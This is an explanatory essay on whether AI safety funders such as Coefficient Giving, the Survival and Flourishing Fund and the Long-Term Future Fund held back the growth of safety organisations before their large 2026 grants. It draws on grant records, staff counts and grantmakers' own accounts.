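# Why AI safety funders have been reluctant to back organisations with large headcounts

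## The claim, the funders and the organisations

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Part of it happens inside general-purpose labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build broadly capable AI models alongside their safety research. Governments run a few institutes. Charities, university groups and small research companies do much of the rest, and many of them depend on grants from a handful of philanthropic foundations and funds.

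Those funders have helped to start dozens of safety organisations over roughly ten years, but very few have grown beyond thirty people. Some people in the field say the funders are partly responsible, because grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend grants, distrusted rapid growth and held good groups back. The claim is about the years before 2026. That year the largest funder began making much bigger grants, including $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, and it now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more.

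### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who still supply most of its money. Its staff usually seek out grantees rather than wait for applications. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking put its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

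The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money; Moskovitz became a second donor in 2026. Several part-time recommenders rate the applicants, and SFF divides the money according to their ratings. For faster funding, about forty people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for "Speculation Grants", which they can approve between rounds. An applicant who wins one is guaranteed a place in the next round.

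Individuals and new groups seeking much smaller sums went to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 and gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. In August 2026, its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and shutting it. The charity that housed it opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds describes as early-stage, fast and tolerant of failure. The new fund is a bet that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive in a field with too few organisations.

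Several newer donors have appeared alongside these three. The table's figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps up to date. Many of the figures are the editors' best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
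| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | $12,000 to $160m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | about $390,000 on average in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | $100,000 to $15m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | not published |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | up to $1m in a joint 2026 call |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | typically $10,000 to $150,000 |
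| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | not published |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250m | not published |

The $409 million is higher than Coefficient Giving's own $351 million because Manifund adds up two whole funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2025 money in this table, so whether "funders" held organisations back in the years in dispute is largely a question about the judgement of one foundation's staff.

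### From seed grant to growth grant

A safety organisation usually begins with a seed grant, which lets a few people start work or test a research plan. At the lower end, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists $300,000 as a ceiling that grants rarely exceed, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers new projects $20,000 to $200,000 for six to twelve months. Grants of this size pay for one or two researchers, perhaps three if they are junior.

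If the early work looks good, the group applies for a renewal, which keeps the same people employed for another year or more. With a growth grant, most of the money would go to people the organisation has not yet hired. Suppose each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads and computing, an invented but plausible figure. A group of twelve then needs $6 million for two years. A group of forty needs $20 million for two years once the new staff are in place, and after that somebody has to find another $10 million a year or the organisation must dismiss most of them.

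Few funders could meet such a request. Three years of the LTFF's entire budget would not have covered it. The small funds and the SFF have helped groups start, but a group that wanted to grow large has had to persuade Coefficient Giving or combine several donors. FAR.AI, a safety research group, raised money from several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF among the funders behind the group's commitments for 2025.

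The stages can also merge. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is formally a renewal, but at $68 million over three years it is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch in the previous four, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Since September 2026, Coefficient Giving has also advertised explicit funding stages through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations. According to Manifund's summary, funding is $200,000 to $2 million at "pre-seed", up to $20 million at "seed", and $20 million to $200 million or more at "scale".

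### How big the organisations are

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the field, among them researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about whom they wanted to hire. They did this for MATS, a programme that places new researchers with experienced mentors. Besides academic and governance groups, they distinguished small technical organisations with fewer than 10 full-time staff or the equivalent (FTE), growing ones with 10 to 30, and "scaling labs", which is their name for the general-purpose labs. ("Scaling" refers there to the models and has nothing to do with staff.)

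The needs differed by class. Small organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. They had little use for managers, partly because the founders could manage and partly because money was generally short. At around 20 staff, organisations developed a strong need for people who could manage projects and other researchers. An organisation that grows past that point therefore has to add a layer of staff who do little research themselves. The scheme stops at 30 staff and has no class for an independent technical organisation of 50 or 150 people.

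Few AI safety organisations had more than 30 staff in 2025. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists 70 technical organisations, three of which had closed, with a total of 645 staff. The mean is about nine staff, and the median, calculated from its list, is five. Forty-four of the 70 have fewer than 10 people, 22 have between 10 and 30, and four have more than 30. Those four are Anthropic's safety staff, the British government's AI Security Institute, METR, which measures what AI models can do and has 31 staff, and Apart Research, which has 40 but also appears in a second row with 10. Among the non-technical groups, only the Centre for the Governance of AI and the European Union's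 AI Office had more than 30.

These figures are rough. McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A reader who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group, replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Another reader, from a Cambridge institute, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people credited to it worked on relevant questions. The list also omits people who do safety research under some other name. These errors are not large enough for the typical group to have fifty people rather than five. A bigger limitation is that the list gives each organisation's staff at only one point in time, so it doesn't show which ones tried to grow.

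Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to technical staff, which would give around 750 by autumn 2026, but that trend predates most of the new money. Some organisations have grown much faster. BlueDot's chief executive wrote in October 2026 that it had gone from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 within a year.

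### Kidd's claim

Ryan Kidd of MATS stated the complaint against funders most clearly in *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025. Under the heading "Growth-aversion" he wrote that "AI safety grantmakers have (sometimes deliberately) throttled the growth of nascent orgs." He argued that a general feeling that fast growth is risky makes founding an organisation seem out of step with the field's culture. Would-be founders then lose confidence that grantmakers will support an ambitious project, so fewer of them build anything. Kidd connected this feeling with a 2022 memo that warned against mass recruitment into AI safety, and pointed out that the leading AI companies kept growing two- or threefold a year in the meantime.

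At the top of the post, Kidd called it "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like" and declared an obvious conflict of interest, since he founds and builds such organisations himself. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists MATS among the foundation's grantees, so Kidd would gain from a funder more willing to pay for growth. He also conceded that throttling can be right in specific cases, and elsewhere in the post he listed tighter grant funding as a last resort if the field grew too fast. Oliver Habryka, who has long experience evaluating grants for the LTFF, attacked the post in the comments, mainly over whether growth lowers quality.

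The more serious problem is that Kidd gave little evidence for his claim. He named no organisation that a funder had held back and no grantmaker who had done it, and he gave no sum requested or refused. He is a better source than most, because he has raised money for a growing organisation and has also helped to select applicants at Manifund. But he is only one source, and the background evidence is less independent of him than it looks. He co-wrote the MATS interview study, and McAleese thanked him for supplying data on organisations.

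The wording also does not necessarily imply reluctance to fund large organisations. "Nascent" organisations are young ones. A grantmaker who tells a group of four to wait a year before growing to ten has throttled a nascent organisation without expressing a view on organisations of a hundred. "Sometimes deliberately" implies that at other times the throttling was unintentional, for instance because of slow decisions or short grants.

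### What counts as reluctance

A test of the claim should count a funder as reluctant only if it refuses or trims a growth request because of the size the organisation would reach, even though it already rates the organisation's work as good enough to fund. Such a funder may find a large plan hard to judge, fear that the staff will depend on its money indefinitely, expect the quality of the work to drop, or worry about helping to create another general-purpose lab.

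Suppose a group of twelve tests AI models for dangerous abilities and asks its main funder for enough money to employ forty. The grantmaker admires the group's reports and has money to spend, but she renews the grant for the twelve, adds three posts, and explains that forty people is too many for this team. A month later she gives seed grants to two new groups that propose much the same tests. This counts as reluctance to back a large organisation because she clearly wanted to fund more of this work, as long as it did not all happen in one place.

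Suppose instead that the group applies to a fund with $2 million left for the year. The manager would like to pay for all forty people but offers $500,000. This funder lacks the money, and would also have had to refuse ten separate groups whose requests added up to the same amount. A richer funder can face a milder version of this constraint when it has the money but sees better uses for it. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals for that reason, even in the year of its largest spending.

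Or suppose the grantmaker has the money but has come to think that tests of this kind reveal little about how models behave in use. She renews the grant for one year and declines the rest. She doubts the work, and would also have declined a request for three extra people. The case is harder to judge when she rates the existing tests highly but thinks poorly of the new project that the other 28 people would work on. Her reason is still doubt about the work if she would also refuse to fund a separate small group to do the new project.

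In the last variation, the organisation does not want to grow. The funder offers to pay for forty staff, but the founder asks for a renewal at twelve because she likes running experiments and has watched friends become full-time managers. This is plausible because many small groups formed around one researcher's ideas, and groups start to need managers at about twenty staff.

Kidd's point about confidence complicates this, because a founder who wants forty people may guess that the funder will object and ask for only fifteen. The funder never has to refuse, and from outside she looks like a founder who prefers to stay small. Her organisation is smaller because of the funder's reluctance if she guessed correctly, and because the two failed to talk if she didn't. There is some sign that founders did ask for less than they wanted. In 2026 Coefficient Giving proudly highlighted cases in which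 its grantmakers had encouraged grantees to bring them bigger plans, which would have been unnecessary if the grantees had already been asking for all they could use.

A public grants database records what a funder paid, but not what the applicant first asked for or why the funder gave less. The admired group of twelve, the group whose tests the grantmaker doubts and the group whose founder dislikes managing would all be listed there as having received another modest renewal.

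## What the grant record shows

Grants databases don't record refusals, but they can still provide evidence against the claim that funders have been reluctant to back large organisations. A funder that objected to size would not have funded such organisations, so the biggest grants made before 2026 are more informative than the many small ones.

### An early exception

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the American government on new technologies and security, starting with AI. The foundation had given $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but CSET would employ policy analysts rather than build AI.

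Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected more frequent demands for government action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came. It acknowledged that the grant was large by its own standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also thought no better chance to fill this gap would come for some time. Much of the case depended on the centre's director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation.

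The foundation also worried that advice on such an uncertain subject might be premature, that attention from a Washington think tank might lead to harmful early regulation, and that new organisations run into unforeseen problems. It would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It did not list the number of people CSET would employ as a concern.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August, almost doubling its total funding to about $102 million. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Open Philanthropy had also funded CSET's creation, so it is unlikely to have had a settled dislike of large organisations.

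CSET is an awkward test case, though. It studies emerging technology in general, so it might not count as a safety organisation under a strict definition, although the foundation filed the grant under risks from advanced AI. Its founding team also came from senior posts in intelligence, defence and universities, and the foundation could ask people across government about Matheny. Few technical safety groups have had leaders whom a funder could check so easily. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy would pay for fifty people under the right director, but it is weaker evidence of how the foundation treated a young research group that wanted to grow.

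### Redwood's first two years

Redwood Research is a non-profit that started in 2021 to do technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Open Philanthropy made four early grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that copies entries from the foundation's grants database. The foundation gave roughly $10 million more in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed $1.27 million, so Redwood received over $20 million in about two years. Around two thirds of that paid for Redwood's own work, and the rest went on Constellation, an office it ran for other people in the field.

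Redwood had almost no track record beyond its founders' reputations when it received its first funding. It employed between 6 and 15 researchers over the period and later shrank after changing its research direction several times. About $14 million was plenty for a team of that size to hire more people, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why Redwood stayed below twenty researchers.

Other groups received substantial sums in these years. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years in 2021, and an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit. None of these grants would have supported an organisation of a hundred people, but all were larger than seed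 grants. At the hypothetical cost of $250,000 per employee a year used earlier, the Center for AI Safety's grant would pay for ten people for two years.

### Typical grants, and the squeeze of 2023

Most grants were far smaller. In 2023, McAleese, who later made the staff count described above, used the funders' databases to calculate typical sizes for AI safety grants. SFF's median grant was $216,000 and its mean $390,000. Open Philanthropy's median was $265,000, but its mean was $1.7 million. The LTFF's median was $23,000.

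SFF's median grant would not have covered one employee for a year at our assumed cost. SFF spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022, less than a forty-person organisation would need for a year, and it had dozens of applicants to consider. We would expect a fund of that size to make small grants, whatever its recommenders thought about growth.

This explanation fits Open Philanthropy less well, because it could afford much more. Its mean grant was over six times its median because it made a few very large grants and many modest ones. McAleese put its total AI safety giving up to 2023 at $307 million. If that total includes CSET, a third of it went to that one think tank, and the technical groups shared the rest with all the other grantees.

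Funding then became tighter, partly because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable fund had collapsed in November 2022. In an online discussion in 2023, one commenter reported that a lack of funds had led the Center for AI Safety to stop hiring and would limit FAR AI (now FAR.AI) to hiring one research engineer in the next few months. Fewer than half of the researchers in that round of the MATS programme had found funding for independent work. The commenter blamed a shortage of large funders, saying that in practice there were only Open Philanthropy and SFF, and that Open Philanthropy was spending less than before the FTX collapse.

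A general shortage of money fits these accounts better than the throttling that Kidd described, because individual researchers were going without funding at the same time as organisations. If funders had been holding back large organisations in particular, they would probably have kept funding individuals and very small groups. At Open Philanthropy, though, the shortage was at least partly a choice. Its main donor was still worth over $12 billion, and larger funders continued to say in private that they wanted to spend large sums on AI safety.

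The commenter later edited the remark to say that the impact of these organisations was too uncertain to be sure that funding was the bottleneck. Another participant argued that an organisation's inability to hire proves little until someone has shown that its work deserves funding. If the funders shared this doubt, they held back because of the quality of the work, not the size of the staff. The commenter still thought the impact of both groups was hard to deny, because both had published several impressive papers. Doubt about the work may explain the funders' decisions, but this has not been established.

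An LTFF manager who joined the discussion wasn't sure why Open Philanthropy spent so little. He suggested that it might have too few grantmakers, lack a settled strategy, or be saving money for later, but not that it disliked large organisations. He said that even with twice its income, the LTFF would probably support independent researchers and its existing grantees before most new organisations. That preference would have made it harder for founders to get funding, but mostly for their first few employees.

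### McAleese's opposite reading

Looking at the same period, McAleese concluded that small projects and individuals lacked money more than organisations did. Open Philanthropy spent about fourteen times as much on AI safety each year as the LTFF and tended to fund organisations, while independent researchers depended on the LTFF.

McAleese also argued that limited evaluation capacity favours established organisations, because a grantmaker who can investigate only so many proposals a year moves more money by approving a few big grants than many small ones. Individuals are also harder to assess because they are less well known, though he conceded that a small grant risks less. He expected demand from individuals to grow faster, because anyone can apply for a year's salary while new organisations take time to set up. One remedy he proposed was for existing organisations to hire more of these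 individuals.

Kidd and McAleese could both be right, since they compare different things. McAleese compared organisations of any size with people working alone or in tiny projects. A group of ten might raise money far more easily than a lone researcher and still fail to raise enough for forty people. McAleese's point about evaluation capacity is harder to reconcile with Kidd's complaint, because a funder short of staff time has a reason to prefer one request for $10 million to twenty for $500,000, unless the larger request takes much more work to investigate. McAleese inferred his conclusion from the funds' budgets and general reasoning about grantmaking and, like Kidd, had no data on what applicants asked for.

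### Mixed signals in 2025

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy would consider funding anything from credits for using commercial AI models to a new research organisation's start-up costs. Most grants would fall between $50,000 and $5 million. At our assumed cost, $5 million pays ten people for two years.

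The call allowed existing research organisations to ask for general support. But anyone who wanted to start a new organisation, or a new team at an existing one, faced more checks and "a higher bar than other grants", including those for academic projects. Of the material discussed here, this comes closest to a published rule against growth, because a growing organisation often needs money for a new team.

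Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the higher bar. The rule would have applied to a three-person start-up as well as to a thirty-person expansion, which suggests that the foundation was cautious about new ventures, not headcount. This fits Kidd's wording, which was about "nascent" organisations, better than it fits a reluctance to fund large ones. The call was also partly an experiment to gauge demand, so a cap near $5 million may have been a guess about what people would ask for.

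At SFF the constraint was money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) compared three rounds in which he had served as a recommender. He struggled to find applications worth funding in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024 and still more in 2025, many of them "growing beyond our ability to support them". He admired these organisations and regretted that the fund couldn't afford them, so he was not trying to keep them small.

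Mowshowitz also gave low priority to training programmes and other field-building, because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other funders to cover the rest. A fast-growing training organisation such as Kidd's MATS would have done badly with him for that reason, regardless of its headcount.

Meanwhile, the largest funder had begun to pay for growth. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) lists a Coefficient Giving grant of $28.7 million to FAR.AI, dated September 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the year's funding would allow the organisation to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a governance division, and support at least 20 fellows annually. Several funders contributed, but Coefficient Giving supplied most of the total if the wiki's copied database entry is right.

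This grant was clearly meant to fund growth, and it went to a group that two years earlier could reportedly afford one new engineer. It came two months before Kidd published his complaint, so whatever had held growth back was already weakening when he described it.

The grant was still unusual for its time. Manifund counted 226 Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. McAleese's mean for the years up to 2023 was $1.7 million. The two calculations cover somewhat different sets of grants, but the foundation seems to have grown mainly by making more grants of about the same size.

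Some grants are small because the programme was designed to make small grants. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research in fields from cryptography to economics. The institute later announced 60 awards and total funding of £27 million. Individual projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The aim is to try many independent ideas at once, so the fund does not suit a researcher who wants to run a fifty-person institute.

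### The large grants of 2026

In July 2026, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety grant the funder had made. Geoffrey Irving leads the non-profit, which started in June under the name Sequent. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI systems for part of the reasoning. It hopes to find either stronger grounds for confidence that an AI system is aligned or clear evidence of why alignment is hard.

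According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) says the organisation started in June, so the talks must have begun at about the same time.

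Successful hiring helps Resolution to meet the condition on the last third of the money. A funder with the reluctance to support a large staff that Kidd alleged would instead reduce its support as the organisation grew. The condition protects Coefficient Giving against paying for posts that Resolution can't fill, and Resolution's leaders know in advance that money for expansion is available.

Several other large grants followed the same pattern. Coefficient Giving said in September that two of its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, at least three times what Redwood had received in its first two years. The press article *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the grant at $36 million. That is about half the larger sum, so it may be one year's share, but the foundation's own figure is safer to use. The awards to Resolution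 and Redwood, together with Epoch AI's $68 million, come to almost $300 million, which is close to everything the foundation had given to AI safety by McAleese's count in 2023.

The foundation also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after first speaking to him. The Astral Codex Ten blog quoted the institute's plan to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by that September. The plan would make the new institute larger than almost every existing technical safety group in about a year.

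Project Tailwind turned this readiness to pay into a published offer. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists pre-seed grants lasting 9 to 18 months, seed grants lasting 18 to 36 months, and scale grants for organisations with a strong record or new ones with an exceptional founding team. A founder whose idea is working can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. At $250,000 per employee, the biggest seed grant, $20 million, would pay for about 27 people over three years or 53 over eighteen months. At the same rate, the usual maximum in the 2025 call would have paid for ten people over two years. Coefficient Giving also became more open to new teams inside existing organisations. In 2025 such teams had to meet the higher bar, but in 2026 it told would-be founders that joining an established organisation might be better because of returns to scale, and invited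 them to propose new teams there.

Grants can grow without a matching increase in staff. Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to budget more for computing and to raise salaries to compete for good people. Resolution will pay well above non-profit and academic rates, and its announcement includes no staffing target. An organisation that doubles its spending per researcher needs a grant twice as large to keep the same headcount.

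Coefficient Giving attributed the increase to a growing belief that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and to its expectation that new philanthropic money was on the way. It did not say that it had been wrong about large organisations. It argued that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations take time to hire and plan. By this account, the foundation's earlier grants were smaller because it felt less urgency, not because it disliked size, though the effect on a grantee who wanted forty staff in 2023 would have been the same.

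### Staff numbers

Headcounts would be better evidence than grant totals, but organisations publish them irregularly. The table collects figures from this section and the previous one for eight organisations. A dash marks a missing figure. Some entries count only researchers, and several are planned figures.

| Organisation | Founded | Earlier headcount | Later headcount | Largest known grant | Main funder |
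|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | at least 8 (2019) | more than 50 (about 2021) | $55m (2019) | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | 15 researchers (peak, 2021–23) | 10 researchers (2023) | over $70m (2026) | Coefficient Giving |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | – | – | $5.2m (2022) | – |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | – | capacity roughly tripling (2026) | $68m (2026) | Coefficient Giving |
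| FAR.AI | 2022 | 15 researchers (January 2026) | over 30 researchers (planned, early 2027) | $28.7m (2025) | Coefficient Giving |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 | 6 (spring 2026) | 20 (October 2026) | – | – |
| Resolution | 2026 | – | – | $160m (2026) | Coefficient Giving |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | 2026 | 10 to 30 (planned, January 2027) | 30 to 100 (planned, September 2027) | $10m (2026) | Coefficient Giving |

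Only CSET, Redwood and BlueDot have actual headcounts for two dates. CSET grew past 50 staff with one foundation's backing. Redwood shrank while it was comparatively well funded, and BlueDot has more than tripled in size during 2026. The other rows are too incomplete to show whether earlier funding would have produced earlier growth.

The table also over-represents organisations that raised money. It cannot include a group that asked for $8 million in 2022, received nothing and closed, or one that settled for six people and never publicly mentioned its larger plan.

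### The missing refusals

Organisations rarely publish the refusals that would answer the question. Most expect to apply to the same funder again and have little to gain from publicising a rejection. Funders have their own reasons for discretion. Mowshowitz, for example, leaves an organisation off his list without comment if he thinks it a poor use of extra money or expects that sharing his full opinion wouldn't help it. This is considerate towards the organisations, but outsiders can't tell whether he found one too large, too weak or already well funded.

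Manifund is an exception, because it is an open platform where everything is public. But its 234 grants in 2025 totalled about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each, and a complete record of requests of that size does not show how funders respond to a plan for forty staff.

Coefficient Giving has come closest to stating a view about size. Even as it announced its expansion, it wrote that "we don't think every organization or idea should scale." Some of its refusals would meet the definition of reluctance if that refers to teams whose existing work it admires, but not if it means only that some ideas are too weak to deserve more money. The foundation gave no examples of organisations it would rather keep small.

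The best indirect evidence comes from grantees that the same foundation has funded at very different levels. It already supported Redwood and Epoch AI when it decided to give them several times as much per year. The quality of their work is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because it would have had to improve a great deal in a short time. The foundation already had the means, since its main donor had been a multi-billionaire throughout, but it became willing to spend more on organisations it already valued. Greater urgency or a larger team of grantmakers could explain that, even if the foundation had never disliked large staffs. Deciding between these explanations would require the budgets that Redwood and Epoch AI proposed before 2025 and the grantmakers' notes on why they approved less.

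## Why a large grant is harder to judge than a small one

Several grantmakers have publicly explained how they decided what to fund, and they rarely mention headcount. They usually complain that they had too few people to judge the proposals, especially proposals to build an organisation.

The argument for caution is that it is hard to tell early on whether a research group will do valuable work, and a large grant risks more money on that uncertain judgement than a small one does. Until recently, funders also employed very few people who could make such judgements well. On this view, it made sense to make small grants first and pay for growth once a group had shown what it could do.

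The history of MATS shows how little evidence a grantmaker may have. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by Stanford students who thought software engineers needed a summer programme on AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and the project had no permanent full-time staff. It grew into MATS, which now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. Coefficient Giving's chief executive tells this story to show that many of the foundation's most important grantees looked unremarkable at first. But he picked a success, and Redwood's changes of direction show that a promising start can also mislead.

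Funders also get poor feedback on their grants. A malaria charity can count cases in the villages it serves, but AI safety funders mostly want to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they have to rely on signs such as published papers or whether other researchers take up an idea. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) points out that a single application usually contains a diagnosis of what the field lacks, a project to fix it and a person to run the project, so the grantmaker has to judge all three at once. When an organisation asks for money to grow, the grantmaker also has to judge whether its founders, who may never have managed a manager, can choose and run a much larger staff.

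### One grantmaker for technical research

In September 2023, when many people in the field were complaining that money was scarce, Ajeya Cotra said that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and that she had no team. The foundation wanted to spend more and could see many projects it might like to fund, including new organisations. But Cotra had spent her first few months, from November 2022, on applicants caught out by the FTX collapse, and renewals and referrals had taken up much of her time since. She chose not to launch an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the replies.

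Open Philanthropy also had "a different and higher bar for funding someone to start an org" than for funding the same person's doctorate, postdoctoral work or career change. In its experience, new organisations often brought complications that academic grants did not, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. Cotra was very uncertain how to think about seeding research organisations in general. Without a settled policy, she had to work through the basic questions again for each application, when she was already short of time.

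Her account doesn't fit well with the argument for small bets, which assumes that funders made those bets fairly freely and became cautious only when a group wanted to grow. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was already cautious about the first grant. A promising researcher could get money to train more easily than money to hire two colleagues, and a group that never received a seed grant could not produce the results that would justify a growth grant. Founders could still seek a first grant from SFF or the LTFF. In 2025 Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new organisations and teams without explaining why, probably continuing the policy Cotra had described.

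Cotra's history of the team suggests, though, that the shortage of staff was less decisive. In *New roles on my team* (October 2023), she recalled that three people, plus a fourth at half time, had run technical grantmaking by about 2020 or 2021. All three left for other work in 2021. For a while nobody was in charge, and Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, personally handled the bigger grants, including Redwood's. Yet Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine or so months of 2023, considerably more than in the several years before, when it had more staff.

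So fewer people were giving away more money. Redwood's early grants show that a senior person who felt confident about a new group could get a large grant approved even when Open Philanthropy barely had a technical team. Open Philanthropy may have lacked people whose judgement it trusted with such decisions more than it lacked staff time. Cotra still thought that with more staff the giving "could pretty readily double or more".

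### Too few judges, or too few good proposals?

Peter Favaloro, who joined Cotra in technical grantmaking, later agreed with a critic that the foundation's capacity to evaluate grants had limited its giving in this area too much. That capacity depended on whether it could hire people with technical knowledge. Favaloro was writing a few months before the 2025 open call, while setting up a second team. But he added that when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" technical grants there were.

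The two halves of this account imply different effects of having more grantmakers. More grantmakers would have made more grants if good proposals were waiting for review, but would mostly have rejected more bad proposals if hardly any good ones existed. Kidd's complaint about throttling fits the first possibility much better.

Jake Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile them. Mendel, a grantmaker on the same team, spends most of his time trying to bring in better proposals, by pitching ideas to researchers or encouraging applicants to aim higher. One applicant asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to try to found something ambitious, and they started Theorem, which works on mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly. They told Mendel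 they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. Before those conversations, a funder looking for excellent proposals would have found a request for $10,000. Favaloro could therefore be short of good proposals partly because he has too few grantmakers.

When a funder advertises, plenty of people apply. The British government's Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and UK AISI shortlisted 101 of the applications. This is good evidence of interest in alignment research, but not of how many research organisations in 2023 had a sound plan to triple in size.

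Open Philanthropy could afford to hire more grantmakers, but Mendel says that fewer people apply than outsiders expect, because the team wants people who could succeed as researchers and most of those would rather do research. When the foundation offered him his job, he was the only candidate left. He expected the foundation to lower its standards slightly in the next round but feared that lowering them a lot would do lasting harm, though he conceded that this might be the wrong trade-off. Another grantmaker has said that few competent people want to do the work full time. Checking a part-timer's judgement takes a funder as long as checking a full-timer's, but the part-timer does perhaps a quarter as much work.

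Expertise in the right subfield also matters. One of Mendel's colleagues thought that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in alignment theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because the colleague knew those areas less well. A researcher who had criticised Coefficient Giving, and then spoke to its staff three times, concluded that the foundation could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers had the technical understanding to recognise it. If that's right, a theoretical group would have struggled to win a growth grant even from a funder that liked large organisations.

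### What the grantmakers knew

In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF and the LTFF. He wanted to know how many had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism. Many AI safety funders drew their staff from that movement, which is concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. One grantmaker had spent a decade as a charity's chief development officer, mainly a fundraising job. Three had worked for a few years at mainstream non-profits, and two had briefly held charity jobs that seemed unrelated to grants. He found nobody who had made grants for a traditional foundation.

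The census is rough, LinkedIn profiles leave things out, and its author had a grievance because his group had just closed after these funders declined to support it. Still, its result matches what the largest funder advertised for. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a notice for the posts Mendel was promoting, lists technical literacy, familiarity with AI safety and good judgement about people and organisations. Published safety research is useful but optional. The notice does not list experience of running or expanding an organisation, although the more senior posts allow for professional experience from other fields.

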